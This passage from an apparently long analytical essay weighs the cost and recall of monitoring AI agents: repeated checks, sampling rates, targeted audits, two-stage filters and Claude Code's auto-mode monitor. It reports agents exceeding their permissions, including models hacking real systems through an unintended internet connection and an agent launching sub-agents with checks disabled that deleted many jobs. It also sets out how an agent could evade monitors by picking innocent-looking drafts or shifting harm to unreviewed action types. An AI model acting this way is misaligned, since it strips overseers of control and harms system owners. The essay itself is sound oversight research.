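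Singhi and colleagues worked out the best split between solutions and checks at each compute budget, C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. If an operator's budget fell to a tenth, the best split would keep about 27% of the solutions and 41% of the checks on each.

Those exponents come from one 8-billion-parameter model on one set of problems, and Iyengar found that a rule based on them transfers poorly. The rule came within 0.1 points of the best possible split on one mathematics set, but fell 1.2 points short on the science questions and 12 points short on another mathematics set, where at small budgets it chose a model that needed more compute for a single run than the budget allowed. Iyengar notes that this tests an adaptation of the rule rather than the original claim. Choosing the split from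 a small labelled trial on the task itself came within 0.8 points of the best in every setting.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found verification worthwhile only when the vote still had room to improve and the verifier was clearly stronger than the model that produced the answers and came from a different model family.

The exponents are little help in deciding how to divide a monitoring budget, because each additional solution is another chance to get the same problem right, while reviewing another action does nothing to improve the review of the previous one. The accounting method still fully applies, so a repeated check is worth paying for only if it catches more harm than spending the same money elsewhere would.

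### Replacing written checks with a score

Montgomery and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier at equal budgets. For 32 solutions to a problem from the 2025 AIME, their scoring verifier used 2% as much compute as writing the solutions. Heimdall, a verifier that writes out its checks, used over 150% as much to check each solution once. Writing the 32 solutions took about 24 minutes on one graphics processor, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and writing out two checks of each took 57 minutes.

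The scores were weak on their own and useful in combination with a vote:

| How the final answer was chosen from 32 solutions | AIME 2025 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Solution with the highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

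At equal compute, the combined methods beat written verification by up to 15.3 points. Written verification did better only with more compute than it takes to write roughly 35 solutions, because further solutions added little by then.

A monitor can't use the combined methods, because it has no other attempts at the same action to count. Only the highest-score row applies to monitoring, and on the AIME that method was almost 6 points worse than a plain vote. It did worse because, with more solutions to choose from, a wrong one is more likely to get a very high score. A monitor that reads a million harmless actions a day has the same problem, because some of them will happen to look terrible and the threshold has to be set according to those.

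The 2% figure doesn't carry over either. Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the scoring verifier has 1.5 billion, so model size accounts for a factor of about 21 in the 76-fold difference in compute. The remaining factor of three or four comes from leaving out the writing and from smaller differences. That factor would be smaller for the monitor in the first section's example, where writing takes only a ninth of the compute, so nearly all the reduction would have to come from using a smaller model.

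### How much a smaller model loses

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) suggests that a verifier's size can matter less than its training. Its 32-billion-parameter verifier scored about 4 points higher than its 7-billion-parameter one, but the difference between individual pairs of training runs was not statistically significant. Training examples from the same domain added 10 to 11 points at either size, so a small verifier trained on same-domain examples would have beaten a large one trained without them. Singhi and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to verify needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model given only a prompt.

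Suitable examples for training a monitor are scarce because the harm they would record has rarely happened yet. Martin and Roger's training experiment showed that planted examples are a limited substitute. A small trained monitor is a reasonable way to save compute when checking for kinds of harm the operator can already describe, but it is risky to use it as the only check.

Making a model skip its reasoning is another way to reduce the compute a verifier uses. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut the tokens written by a factor of 27 to 40 when a model looked for errors in mathematics, but only 39% to 56% of the errors it reported were real. That is a poor result even for a test set where errors are common. If only one action in ten thousand were harmful, the same verifier would overwhelm its operator with false alarms.

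An operator can also keep a large model and use it less often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how often a verifier scores a solution while another model is still writing it. After each check, the search drops the weakest partial solutions and continues the others. With a strong solver, checking every third step reached about 88% on a mathematics test, while checking every step scored slightly lower and used four times the compute. A weaker solver did best with a check at every step. At high compute budgets, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used at every second step beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step, but it did worse at low budgets.

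Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Harder problems in the mathematics test needed more frequent checks, but on the AIME, which is even harder, less frequent checks did better at medium and high budgets.

Chen and colleagues cut compute by more than half by adjusting the interval between checks to the problem and the compute available. Most of the saving came from writing fewer partial solutions, which a monitor doesn't do, so the total is no guide to what a monitor would save. The finding more relevant to monitoring is that over half of the verifier's scores moved by less than 1% of their range across two steps, so many of the checks gave the search little new information. Where the checks go can matter as much as how many there are. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), 54 selectively placed verifier calls gave 51.8% accuracy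 on a mathematics test, while 64 calls spread over everything gave 45.0%.

This lends some support to reviewing an agent after every tenth action instead of after every action. It doesn't support leaving the other nine actions out of the review, because one of them may be the action that would have changed the score.

### Stopping the vote once it is settled

If the first two of three votes agree, the third can't change the result. Li and Li (2026) generalize this in *From Discovery to Decision* by stopping the vote as soon as the leader would still win if every remaining vote went to its nearest rival. This always gives the same result as the full vote, including when the full vote is wrong.

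In a replay on 100 mathematics problems, with 32 votes on each, the rule saved 41.9% of the tokens for one reasoning model and 40.6% for a smaller one. No rule with the same guarantee can save more than half, because the leading answer needs about half the votes before its win is certain. The savings came close to that limit because the models nearly always gave the same answer each time they were asked the same problem. For the larger model, the winner was certain at the 17th vote, the earliest possible, in 91.5% of cases.

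Rules that stop when the outcome is merely very likely save more. One that stops at 95% confidence that the leader is ahead of the runner-up saved 78.4% of the tokens without changing any of 200 results. On a separate set of 1,200 questions with 16 votes each, three such rules changed 1, 6 and 22 results. But these rules are not always harmless. In the study of geometry proofs, a rule that stopped once the leading answer was far enough ahead used 5 solutions on average and was right 46.9% of the time on hard problems, compared with 50.7% for always using 4.

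Most monitors would settle their votes as early as the rule allows, because nearly all actions are harmless and most look harmless. If three checks each have an independent 1% false positive rate, the first two agree on about 98% of harmless actions, so the monitor runs an average of 2.02 checks on them instead of 3. Without caching, stopping early saves almost a third of the cost. If the transcript is already stored, as in the first section's example, the third check costs only 0.7 of the total 6.9 cents, so stopping early saves about 10%. The second and third checks could run at the same time once the first has stored the transcript, so waiting to see whether the third is needed adds some delay, but only for the roughly 2% of harmless actions where the first two disagree.

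The same idea works for a monitor that averages scores. Suppose it flags an action when the average of three scores from 1 to 10 is at least 6. If the first two scores are 1 and 2, even a 10 on the third check would bring the average to only 4.3, so the monitor can skip that check.

### Repeated checks on a single action

A verifier that picks among many solutions can reject a good one without much harm, because others remain. In Iyengar's tests on a set of real software bugs, an agent given one attempt per bug fixed 32.5% of them. Discarding every attempt that an AI judge scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge threw out working repairs. With four or more attempts per bug, a strict threshold became worthwhile. A monitor always has only one attempt to judge, so the operator has to compare different numbers of checks at the same false positive rate.

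Majority voting is often a poor way to combine a monitor's checks. If a monitor flags a subtle harmful action on 40% of runs, one check catches it 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a majority of five 32%. Adding runs lowers the catch rate because a majority vote favours the monitor's more frequent verdict, which here is to allow the action. If the operator instead flags any action that at least two of five runs flag, the harmful action is caught 66% of the time. Under that rule, a harmless action with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each run would be flagged only 0.1% of the time. The operator can therefore treat the number of flags as a score and choose a threshold for it.

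Some false alarms also recur across runs, which weakens the gain. If half of the 1% comes from harmless actions that the monitor flags on every run, the false positive rate can't fall below 0.5% however the operator counts the votes. In the fleet with a million actions, that is still about 5,000 false alarms a day.

Averaging repeated checks can help at a strict threshold even when their scores are strongly correlated. If a monitor has 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and its repeated scores are as correlated as those in the study by Kwok and colleagues, then by the bell-curve formula, averaging three checks would raise recall to about 87%, and averaging 16 would raise it to about 90%. Cutting from 16 checks to three would therefore lower recall by about 3 points, and cutting from three to one would lower it by about 7. Results with real scores can be worse than the formula predicts,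 so these figures are only a reason to run the test.

Adding a second model may be better value than repeating checks with the first. The second model can't reuse the first's stored transcript, so using two models at Sonnet 5.5's price would cost 9 cents per action, about the same as seven cached checks by one model (9.7 cents). The seven checks are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones, given the correlation implied by Kwok and colleagues' results, while two models with the correlation that Kohli measured are equivalent to about 1.4. The correlations come from different tasks, and the comparison assumes that the second model is as good as the first. If it is much weaker, Kohli's panels suggest that the operator would do better with the stronger model alone.

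These calculations assume that the agent isn't trying to evade the monitor. An agent that drafts several versions of a harmful command and keeps the one that looks most innocent is searching for mistakes the monitor repeats from vote to vote. Even without deceit, Montgomery and colleagues found that when they picked the highest-scoring of many solutions, accuracy soon levelled off and sometimes fell as the number of solutions grew. More votes by the same monitor add little protection, since a draft chosen this way would pass most of them. The 10% of cases that every vote gets wrong could then grow to include nearly all of the agent's harmful commands.

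More capable agents may have the same effect without intending to. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, passed a fixed set of tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Verifiers that output a score also let through more of a stronger model's mistakes at a fixed threshold, but this difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each model. A monitor's recall can therefore fall when the operator upgrades the agent without changing the monitor, and the number of checks that was enough for the old agent needs to be tested again on the new one.

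## Reviewing only a share of the actions

An operator can also keep each review the same but review fewer actions. In the fleet with a million actions a day, reviewing a random 5% would cut the daily bill from $45,000 to $2,250. The saving is smaller if caching was already reducing the bill for full coverage, because the stored transcript often expires between occasional reviews.

### The chance of catching something

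If the operator reviews a random share s of all actions with a monitor whose recall is r, the chance of catching any one harmful action is s × r. For k harmful actions, with independent sampling and independent verdicts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s × r)^k

The table applies this to a monitor with 90% recall.

| Harmful actions | 1% coverage | 5% coverage | 25% coverage | Full coverage |
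|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 20.6% | 72.0% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 60.2% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 90.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a monitor reviews only 5% of actions, it will almost certainly miss a single harmful action. Even perfect recall would raise the chance of catching it only from 4.5% to 5%.

Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If a badly worded instruction makes agents delete other people's temporary files three times an hour, a 5% sample will probably reveal it within a day, and the operator can fix the instruction. On average, the first catch comes at the 22nd deletion. An operator can tolerate 21 unnoticed deletions of this kind, but an agent that sends a customer database to an outside address does lasting damage the first time.

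The formula overestimates the chance of catching an agent when a monitor's misses have a common cause. Suppose the monitor always recognises nine out of ten kinds of harm and never recognises the tenth. If an agent repeats one kind of harm 50 times, and nobody knows in advance which kind it will be, the chance of catching it is 83%, not the 90% that the formula gives. More repetitions can't raise the chance above 90%.

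Whether the operator samples sessions or actions also matters. If all 50 harmful actions happen in one session and the operator picks 5% of sessions to review in full, there is a 95% chance that the monitor reviews none of them. Picking 5% of actions instead spreads the reviews across sessions. If the monitor also reads the session's record up to each sampled action, a harmful action followed by 20 others has about a 66% chance of appearing in at least one review, instead of 5%. The monitor still has to spot it among everything else in the record, and by then the action has already run.

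Lower coverage also reduces false alarms. With a 1% false positive rate, cutting coverage to 5% would reduce the example fleet's false alarms from 10,000 a day to about 500, but catches would fall in the same proportion, from 90 a day to 4.5. If the operator instead kept full coverage and raised the threshold until only 500 false alarms remained, the bell-curve formula predicts about 62 catches a day. Real scores may produce fewer, but raising the threshold would still catch more than sampling unless the number fell below 4.5. Sampling is therefore a way to save compute, and an operator who mainly wants to save reviewers' time should raise the threshold first.

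### How many reviews are enough

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. In the audits it proposes, independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written research to check their understanding of it, but the formula works for any kind of review. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the last applies the same formula to the example fleet, where one action in 10,000 is harmful.

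| Share of items that would fail | Reviews for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 23,000 | about 46,000 |

Seventeen audits every three months would therefore be enough to notice that 25% of a laboratory's projects had nobody who understood them. The calculation assumes that auditors choose projects at random and that failures are independent of each other. If the failures were concentrated in one team, 17 audits spread over the whole laboratory could miss them more easily. The figures also assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. A monitor with 90% recall would need about 51,000 reviews, instead of 46,000, in the last row of the table.

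All these numbers are for finding *one* failure, which is enough if it leads to a wider investigation. This suits Bodkin and colleagues, whose audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding. The same sample is of little use to an operator who needs to stop each harmful action.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* considers the opposite case, where the sample turns up nothing. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far a reader should trust an AI-written document after someone has checked a few of its claims and found no errors. If a bad document has f false claims among n, and the checker picks b of them at random, the bad document passes with probability

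q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the probability that the document was sound before the check, the probability after it passes is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a document is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. If it has 10 claims and a checker finds no errors in five of them, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If it has 80 claims, the same result raises the probability only to 53%. To reach 80%, the checker has to find no errors in 5 claims out of 10 or 40 out of 80. To reach 90%, the numbers are 7 out of 10 or 53 out of 80.

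Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures with documents assembled from claims that people had labelled true or false. They used the labels in place of a real checker, so the experiment tests the arithmetic and not whether a checker would notice the errors. The 50% starting point is also far from typical for monitoring. If 99% of sessions are harmless and a bad session has 2 harmful actions among 80, checking five actions and finding none harmful raises the probability that the session is harmless only from 99.0% to 99.1%.

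Bodkin and colleagues' counts do not depend on the size of the laboratory, while Bańka and Chudziak's budgets grow with the length of the document, because the two hold different things fixed. Seventeen audits are enough for a laboratory of any size if a quarter of its projects always fail. Bańka and Chudziak keep the number of errors at two, so each added claim makes errors rarer and the checker has to check more. When they let the errors grow in proportion to the document, going from 10 claims to 80 lowered confidence after a passed check only from 82% to 76%.

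If a fleet doubles in size, the same number of reviews will therefore still detect a bad instruction that affects every agent, but detecting one rogue session will take twice as many reviews.

When an operator reviews a sample of actions and finds nothing harmful, it can still calculate an upper limit on the number of harmful actions it missed. If it reviews 5% of a day's million actions with 90% recall and finds nothing harmful, that limit is 67 harmful actions at the 95% confidence level.

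### Choosing which actions to review

Random selection uses most reviews on actions that could hardly do any harm. Suppose that 10% of actions delete files or contact outside servers, and that these account for 80 of the fleet's 100 harmful actions a day. An operator with enough compute to review 5% of all actions could review a random half of this group. With 90% recall, the monitor would catch 36 harmful actions a day, compared with 4.5 under random selection from all actions.

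In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested targeted selection on groups of AI agents that pass each other their results. They instructed a fifth of the agents to insert false claims or corrupted results. An auditing model could inspect only a limited number of outputs in each round, and a scheduling program chose which ones. The program weighted each output by the number of rounds since its agent's last audit, multiplied by the number of outputs that depended on it, including the output itself. It then picked the audit points that removed the most unchecked weight from later work. When an audit found a problem, the agents redid the affected part.

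The table shows the results on 150 hard reasoning questions and on a set of tasks where agents develop research ideas.

| Audits | Score on reasoning | Score on research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 0.377 |
| 20% of possible points, targeted | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| 40%, random | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| 40%, targeted | 0.860 | 0.902 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| No corrupted agents and no audits | 0.920 | 0.897 |

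Most of the benefit came from auditing some of the points, even when they were chosen at random. On the reasoning questions, random audits at 40% of the points recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to the corrupted agents, and targeted audits recovered almost nine tenths. That advantage of 4 percentage points amounts to six questions out of 150, though each figure is an average of three runs. The advantage was twice as large on the research tasks, where targeted audits at 40% of the points did as well as auditing every point.

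Low coverage worked so well partly because each audit read everything since the previous audit points, including the work of agents the program had not selected. The scores measure whether the group finished its task properly rather than recall, so they would not drop if an agent did the task correctly but leaked a password along the way.

Auditing less often also reduced false alarms. When no agents were corrupted, auditing every point wrongly flagged 12% of the reasoning runs and 16% of the research runs. Auditing 40% of the points lowered those rates to 4.7% and 6%. However, the agents had to redo more work because the auditor found problems later. On the reasoning questions, cutting audits from 100% of the points to 20% saved about 4,800 tokens of auditing but added 1,900 tokens of repeated work, for a net saving of about 2,900 tokens.

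On a third set of tasks, removing the time since the last audit from the weight lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.758, and removing the number of dependent outputs lowered it to 0.793. A simple rule that no agent should go unreviewed for too long may therefore provide much of the benefit of targeting.

### When the agent can anticipate the choice

In the example where the operator reviews only deletions and outside contacts, the reviews cannot catch 20 of the 100 harmful actions. An agent that learned the rule could switch the other 80 to types of action that the operator doesn't review. Wang and colleagues' corrupted agents followed fixed instructions, so the experiment does not show how well targeting would work against agents that noticed who had just been audited.

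Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out what an auditor should do when everyone knows the audit rates and responds to them. In their example, applicants to a welfare office can exaggerate their need to get a larger payment, and the office can audit only some of them. The office announces the probability of an audit for each kind of claim, and the applicants then settle into whichever stable pattern of claims is worst for the office.

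In one case, an honest claim pays 1 and a false claim pays 2, but a liar who gets audited loses 4. If the office audits a share p of the larger claims, lying is worth 2 − 4p on average, which is more than the honest payment of 1 whenever p is below 25%. Raising the share from 24% to 26% therefore moves everyone who qualifies for the smaller payment from lying to telling the truth.

If an agent doesn't respond to audits, the same cut in coverage, from 26% to 24%, would reduce catches by only a thirteenth. With agents that do respond, an operator could cut coverage several times without consequence, conclude that reviews hardly matter, and then make one more cut that removes the deterrent altogether.

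A larger penalty lets the office audit less. If a liar lost 8 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. But if the audit budget is below the threshold, everyone lying is a stable outcome however the office allocates its audits.

In the model, some random review has to remain, because if the office never audits one kind of claim, everyone who would gain by falsely making that claim will do so. The office can ignore claims that nobody would gain by faking. For the rest, the best policies audit more often where lying pays more, so that every lie is about equally unattractive. Applicants may know the audit rates as long as they can't predict which claims the office will pick. Das and colleagues also prove that the office gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing the claims, provided that penalties don't grow by a larger percentage than payments do.

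An operator can follow the same policy by setting a review rate for each type of action and picking at random within each type. In the earlier example, moving a fifth of the reviews to the 90% of actions that seemed safe would reduce catches from 36 a day to 29, but the operator would learn whether harm was shifting to those actions. At first the monitor would find a harmful action among them only about once every five days, so a sudden increase would be noticeable.

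Deterrence requires a penalty the agent wants to avoid. Das and colleagues assume the penalty is at least as large as the gain from lying. An operator can retrain a misbehaving agent or withdraw it from use, but neither threat would deter an agent whose harmful action put it beyond the operator's reach. It isn't clear that current agents weigh such threats at all. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, attributes the worst incidents to "reckless excessive measures" in pursuit of a task. For a reckless agent that doesn't consider audits, s × r is the better guide.

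According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring misses some agent use "in ways which could in principle be predicted by a sufficiently situational aware AI". Anthropic argues that these gaps work more like a fixed cut in recall than like a loophole. When staff asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the monitoring system's main weaknesses, the models did not mention these gaps. If they answered honestly, that is reasonable evidence that those models were unaware of the gaps, but the test has to be repeated for every new model. If an agent did find the gaps, its chance of getting caught there would be zero instead of s × r.

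Tests by a person show how much such knowledge helps an attacker. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system. The monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy found, although it flagged 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by a model.

### How much of their own agents' work AI companies review

OpenAI reviews almost everything its coding agents do inside the company. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, less than 0.1% of this traffic went unmonitored in March 2026, and the review came within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole conversation, including the agent's private reasoning.

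Anthropic reviews some of its traffic in full and samples the rest. The April risk report gives the rates, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site ai.rud.is, lists the same rates. A prompt is everything the model is given to read in one call, and a completion is what it writes in response. A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
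|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, common scaffolds | Completion only | 100% |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Calls that take actions, common scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02% |

In April both monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but by August the one that reads prompts had moved to Opus 4.8. That monitor also reads whatever the completion-only monitor flags. A second stage then filters out common false alarms, and people read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

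Reviewing 25% of calls covers more than 25% of the actions, because each prompt contains the session so far. If an agent makes nine more calls after a harmful one, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten is reviewed. The last call in a session has only a 25% chance of being reviewed. According to ai.rud.is, about half of all tokens from the common scaffolds reach this monitor at some point.

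Even with this effect, a 0.2% sampling rate is very low. A session with 50 calls has about a 10% chance of having any call reviewed, and one with 500 calls has about a 63% chance. ai.rud.is also reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate.

During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic reports that the earliest cases dated from April but were discovered only after it began going through the transcripts on July 23. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

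In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He says that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and that there were three incidents of hacking real websites.

Sampling could easily explain why nobody noticed the hacking. If Anthropic had sampled these evaluations at 0.2% and each incident had been a single call, the chance of reviewing at least one of the three would have been 0.6%. With 100 calls per incident, it would have been about 45%. Sampling can't easily explain why the open connection went unnoticed, though, because a 0.2% sample of 141,006 cases would include about 280 of them. Either those transcripts showed no sign of the connection or the monitors were not set up to detect one, and reviewing more transcripts would not have fixed either problem.

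Anthropic was able to investigate in July because it had kept the transcripts. Storing a record costs far less than having a model read it, so an operator who can afford to review only 5% of actions should still log all of them.

ai.rud.is describes another case, in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of this from the deletion. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm it.

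On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For evaluations, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run.

OpenAI's remaining gap resembles the one on Anthropic's cluster because it consists mainly of custom-built and local setups. If OpenAI skipped a random 0.1% of actions, its overall recall would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the gap covers particular setups rather than random actions, so the monitor's recall in those setups is zero, however many harmful actions an agent takes.

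## Spending more only where a cheap check raises doubt

In two-stage review, a low-compute check covers every action, and only the actions it flags as suspicious get a second check that uses more compute. Few harmless actions reach the second check, so the average compute per action can fall a long way while every action is still reviewed. An operator who reviews only a sample, by contrast, has to pick actions at random or by type, without knowing which ones look suspicious. The drawback of two-stage review is that the second check can't catch harm that the first one misses.

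### What two stages cost and catch

If the cheap check, or filter, clears an action, the action runs and no monitor looks at it again. If the filter flags it, the system escalates the action to a more expensive monitor, usually one that reasons, and that monitor decides. The average cost per action is

c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the filter, c₂ is the cost of the expensive review and e is the share of actions that the filter escalates. Since almost all actions are harmless, e is practically equal to the filter's false positive rate.

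The system catches a harmful action only if both checks flag it, so its recall is the filter's recall times the second monitor's recall on the harmful actions it receives. If the filter flags 95% of harmful actions and the second monitor flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second monitor would raise that only to 95%. False positive rates multiply in the same way, which reduces false alarms. A false alarm from the filter leads to one more review, but the second monitor never sees a harmful action that the filter misses, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for the filter to flag an action.

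Losses add up quickly when there are more than two checks. Five checks that each keep 95% of the cases that matter keep only 77% between them. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that stops AI agents' runs early when they are likely to fail, but must avoid stopping runs that would have succeeded. The system sets all its thresholds together to meet one target for the share of successful runs it keeps. In tests, every configuration came within one standard deviation of its target. An operator can tune a filter and a compute-heavy monitor together in the same way.

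Two stages can work better than the stronger monitor alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. Their best filters cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance, and some combinations of filter and classifier slightly outperformed the strongest classifier. They think these combinations did better because the two models make different mistakes. With a low threshold, the filter clears many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged, and very few harmful ones. They also warn that the advantage may disappear against an attacker, who only has to fool the weaker model to keep a prompt away from the stronger one.

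### How Claude Code's auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, uses no compute to check some actions, a little for most of the others and more for a few. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run without a check. Auto mode also skips the check for file edits inside the project directory, which the user can review and undo through version control, and for actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.

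The monitor's recall on exempt actions is zero, so the exemptions must not cover anything that could do serious damage. Auto mode therefore ignores user rules that would let almost any code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created some rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were this broad. An agent could also write a harmful script through an exempt edit and then run it, but running it is not exempt, and the monitor is instructed to judge what the script does.

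Everything else goes to the filter, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. In the March version, the filter was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to answer in a single token whether to block the action and was told to lean towards blocking. If it answered yes, the same model read the same input again, with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

Anthropic measured false positives on tool calls by its employees. The "overeager" actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The data leaks were synthetic, and many were disguised.

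| Version | False positives (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms, but it also cleared some harmful actions that the filter had flagged. The filter caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the whole system caught 83%, so the reasoning stage kept flagged about 89% (83 / 93.4) of those the filter caught. For the data leaks, it kept flagged about 96% (94.3 / 98.2).

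The reasoning stage caused most of the misses, clearing 39 of the 57 leaks that got through. The filter missed the other 18. Making the filter more cautious could catch at most those 18, and the reasoning stage might still clear some of them.

The figures for overeager actions are very uncertain. The 17% represents only nine misses, and its range, as given earlier, is roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% has a range of about 2% to 17%. It does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs. The two versions differ by only five or six actions. The leak figures are much less uncertain, but an obvious leak may be easier to recognise than an agent that does slightly more than the user wanted.

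In the example fleet, with 100 harmful actions among a million, the filter alone would catch 93 of them and raise about 85,000 false alarms a day. Adding the reasoning stage would reduce the false alarms to about 4,000 and the catches to 83. Only about 2% of the remaining alarms would be real, which is tolerable as long as each false alarm leads only to a retry.

### Better judgement or a higher threshold

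The bell-curve measure d′ suggests that reasoning made the monitor better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. The table alone can't show this, because a higher threshold would also have reduced false positives and increased misses. Adding the reasoning stage raises d′ from 2.88 to 3.61 on the overeager actions and from 3.47 to 4.23 on the data leaks. If Anthropic had instead raised the filter's threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls, then by the d′ formula recall would have fallen to about 59% on the overeager actions and 79% on the leaks, compared with 83% and 94% for the two-stage system.

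A benefit here is not certain, because real scores may not fit the formula and reasoning lowered recall at strict false positive rates in experiments by Chegini and colleagues.

Anthropic could get a better answer from the filter's own scores. It could record the probability that the filter assigns to "yes" for every call in the three test sets, find the threshold at which the filter flags 40 of the 10,000 harmless calls, and count the harmful actions above that threshold. If the filter still caught about 83% and 94% of them, a stricter threshold would have achieved as much as the reasoning did. Anthropic would also need to test the filter without the instruction to lean towards blocking, because the reasoning stage drops that instruction, which could account for some of the difference.

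### What the monitor reads and what it still misses

Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's text because the agent might talk the monitor into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes tool results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions that could mislead the monitor.

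Anthropic also tested other inputs. Including the agent's text and the tool results made the monitor worse on the overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's view of events more influence. Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the monitor blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the monitor lacks some of the evidence it needs to judge an action. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. The agent still reads tool results, so a separate check scans them and warns the agent about anything that looks like a hostile instruction.

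When an agent hands a task to a second agent, its instruction appears in the second agent's record where the user's request would normally be, so the task looks as if the user had authorised it. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's whole history before the results go back to the first agent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor would treat this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every rewording made the monitor worse overall. More reasoning may not help either, because it gives the monitor more chances to find something that looks like approval.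 This could explain why the reasoning stage caused most of the misses.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that the monitor might allow a risky action because it lacked information about the user's environment. This problem was easier to fix. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system and shared what had worked, Anthropic gave the monitor selected facts. The monitor is now shown the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. These facts restore some of the context lost with the tool results, without the free text that made tool results risky.

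### How much the filter saves

If a reasoning review uses 50 times as much compute as the filter, auto mode's 8.5% escalation rate gives an average of 1 + 0.085 × 50 = 5.25 units per action, where one unit is the compute for one filter check. Reasoning about every action would take 50 units per action. Reasoning accounts for 4.25 of the 5.25 units, so halving the filter's false positive rate would lower the average to about 3.1.

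A ratio of 50 is realistic when a monitor reasons at length about a short command, but not when it reads a long transcript. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token transcript, reading costs 4 cents and reasoning adds only half a cent. Two-stage review would cost 4.4 cents on average, which saves less than 3%.

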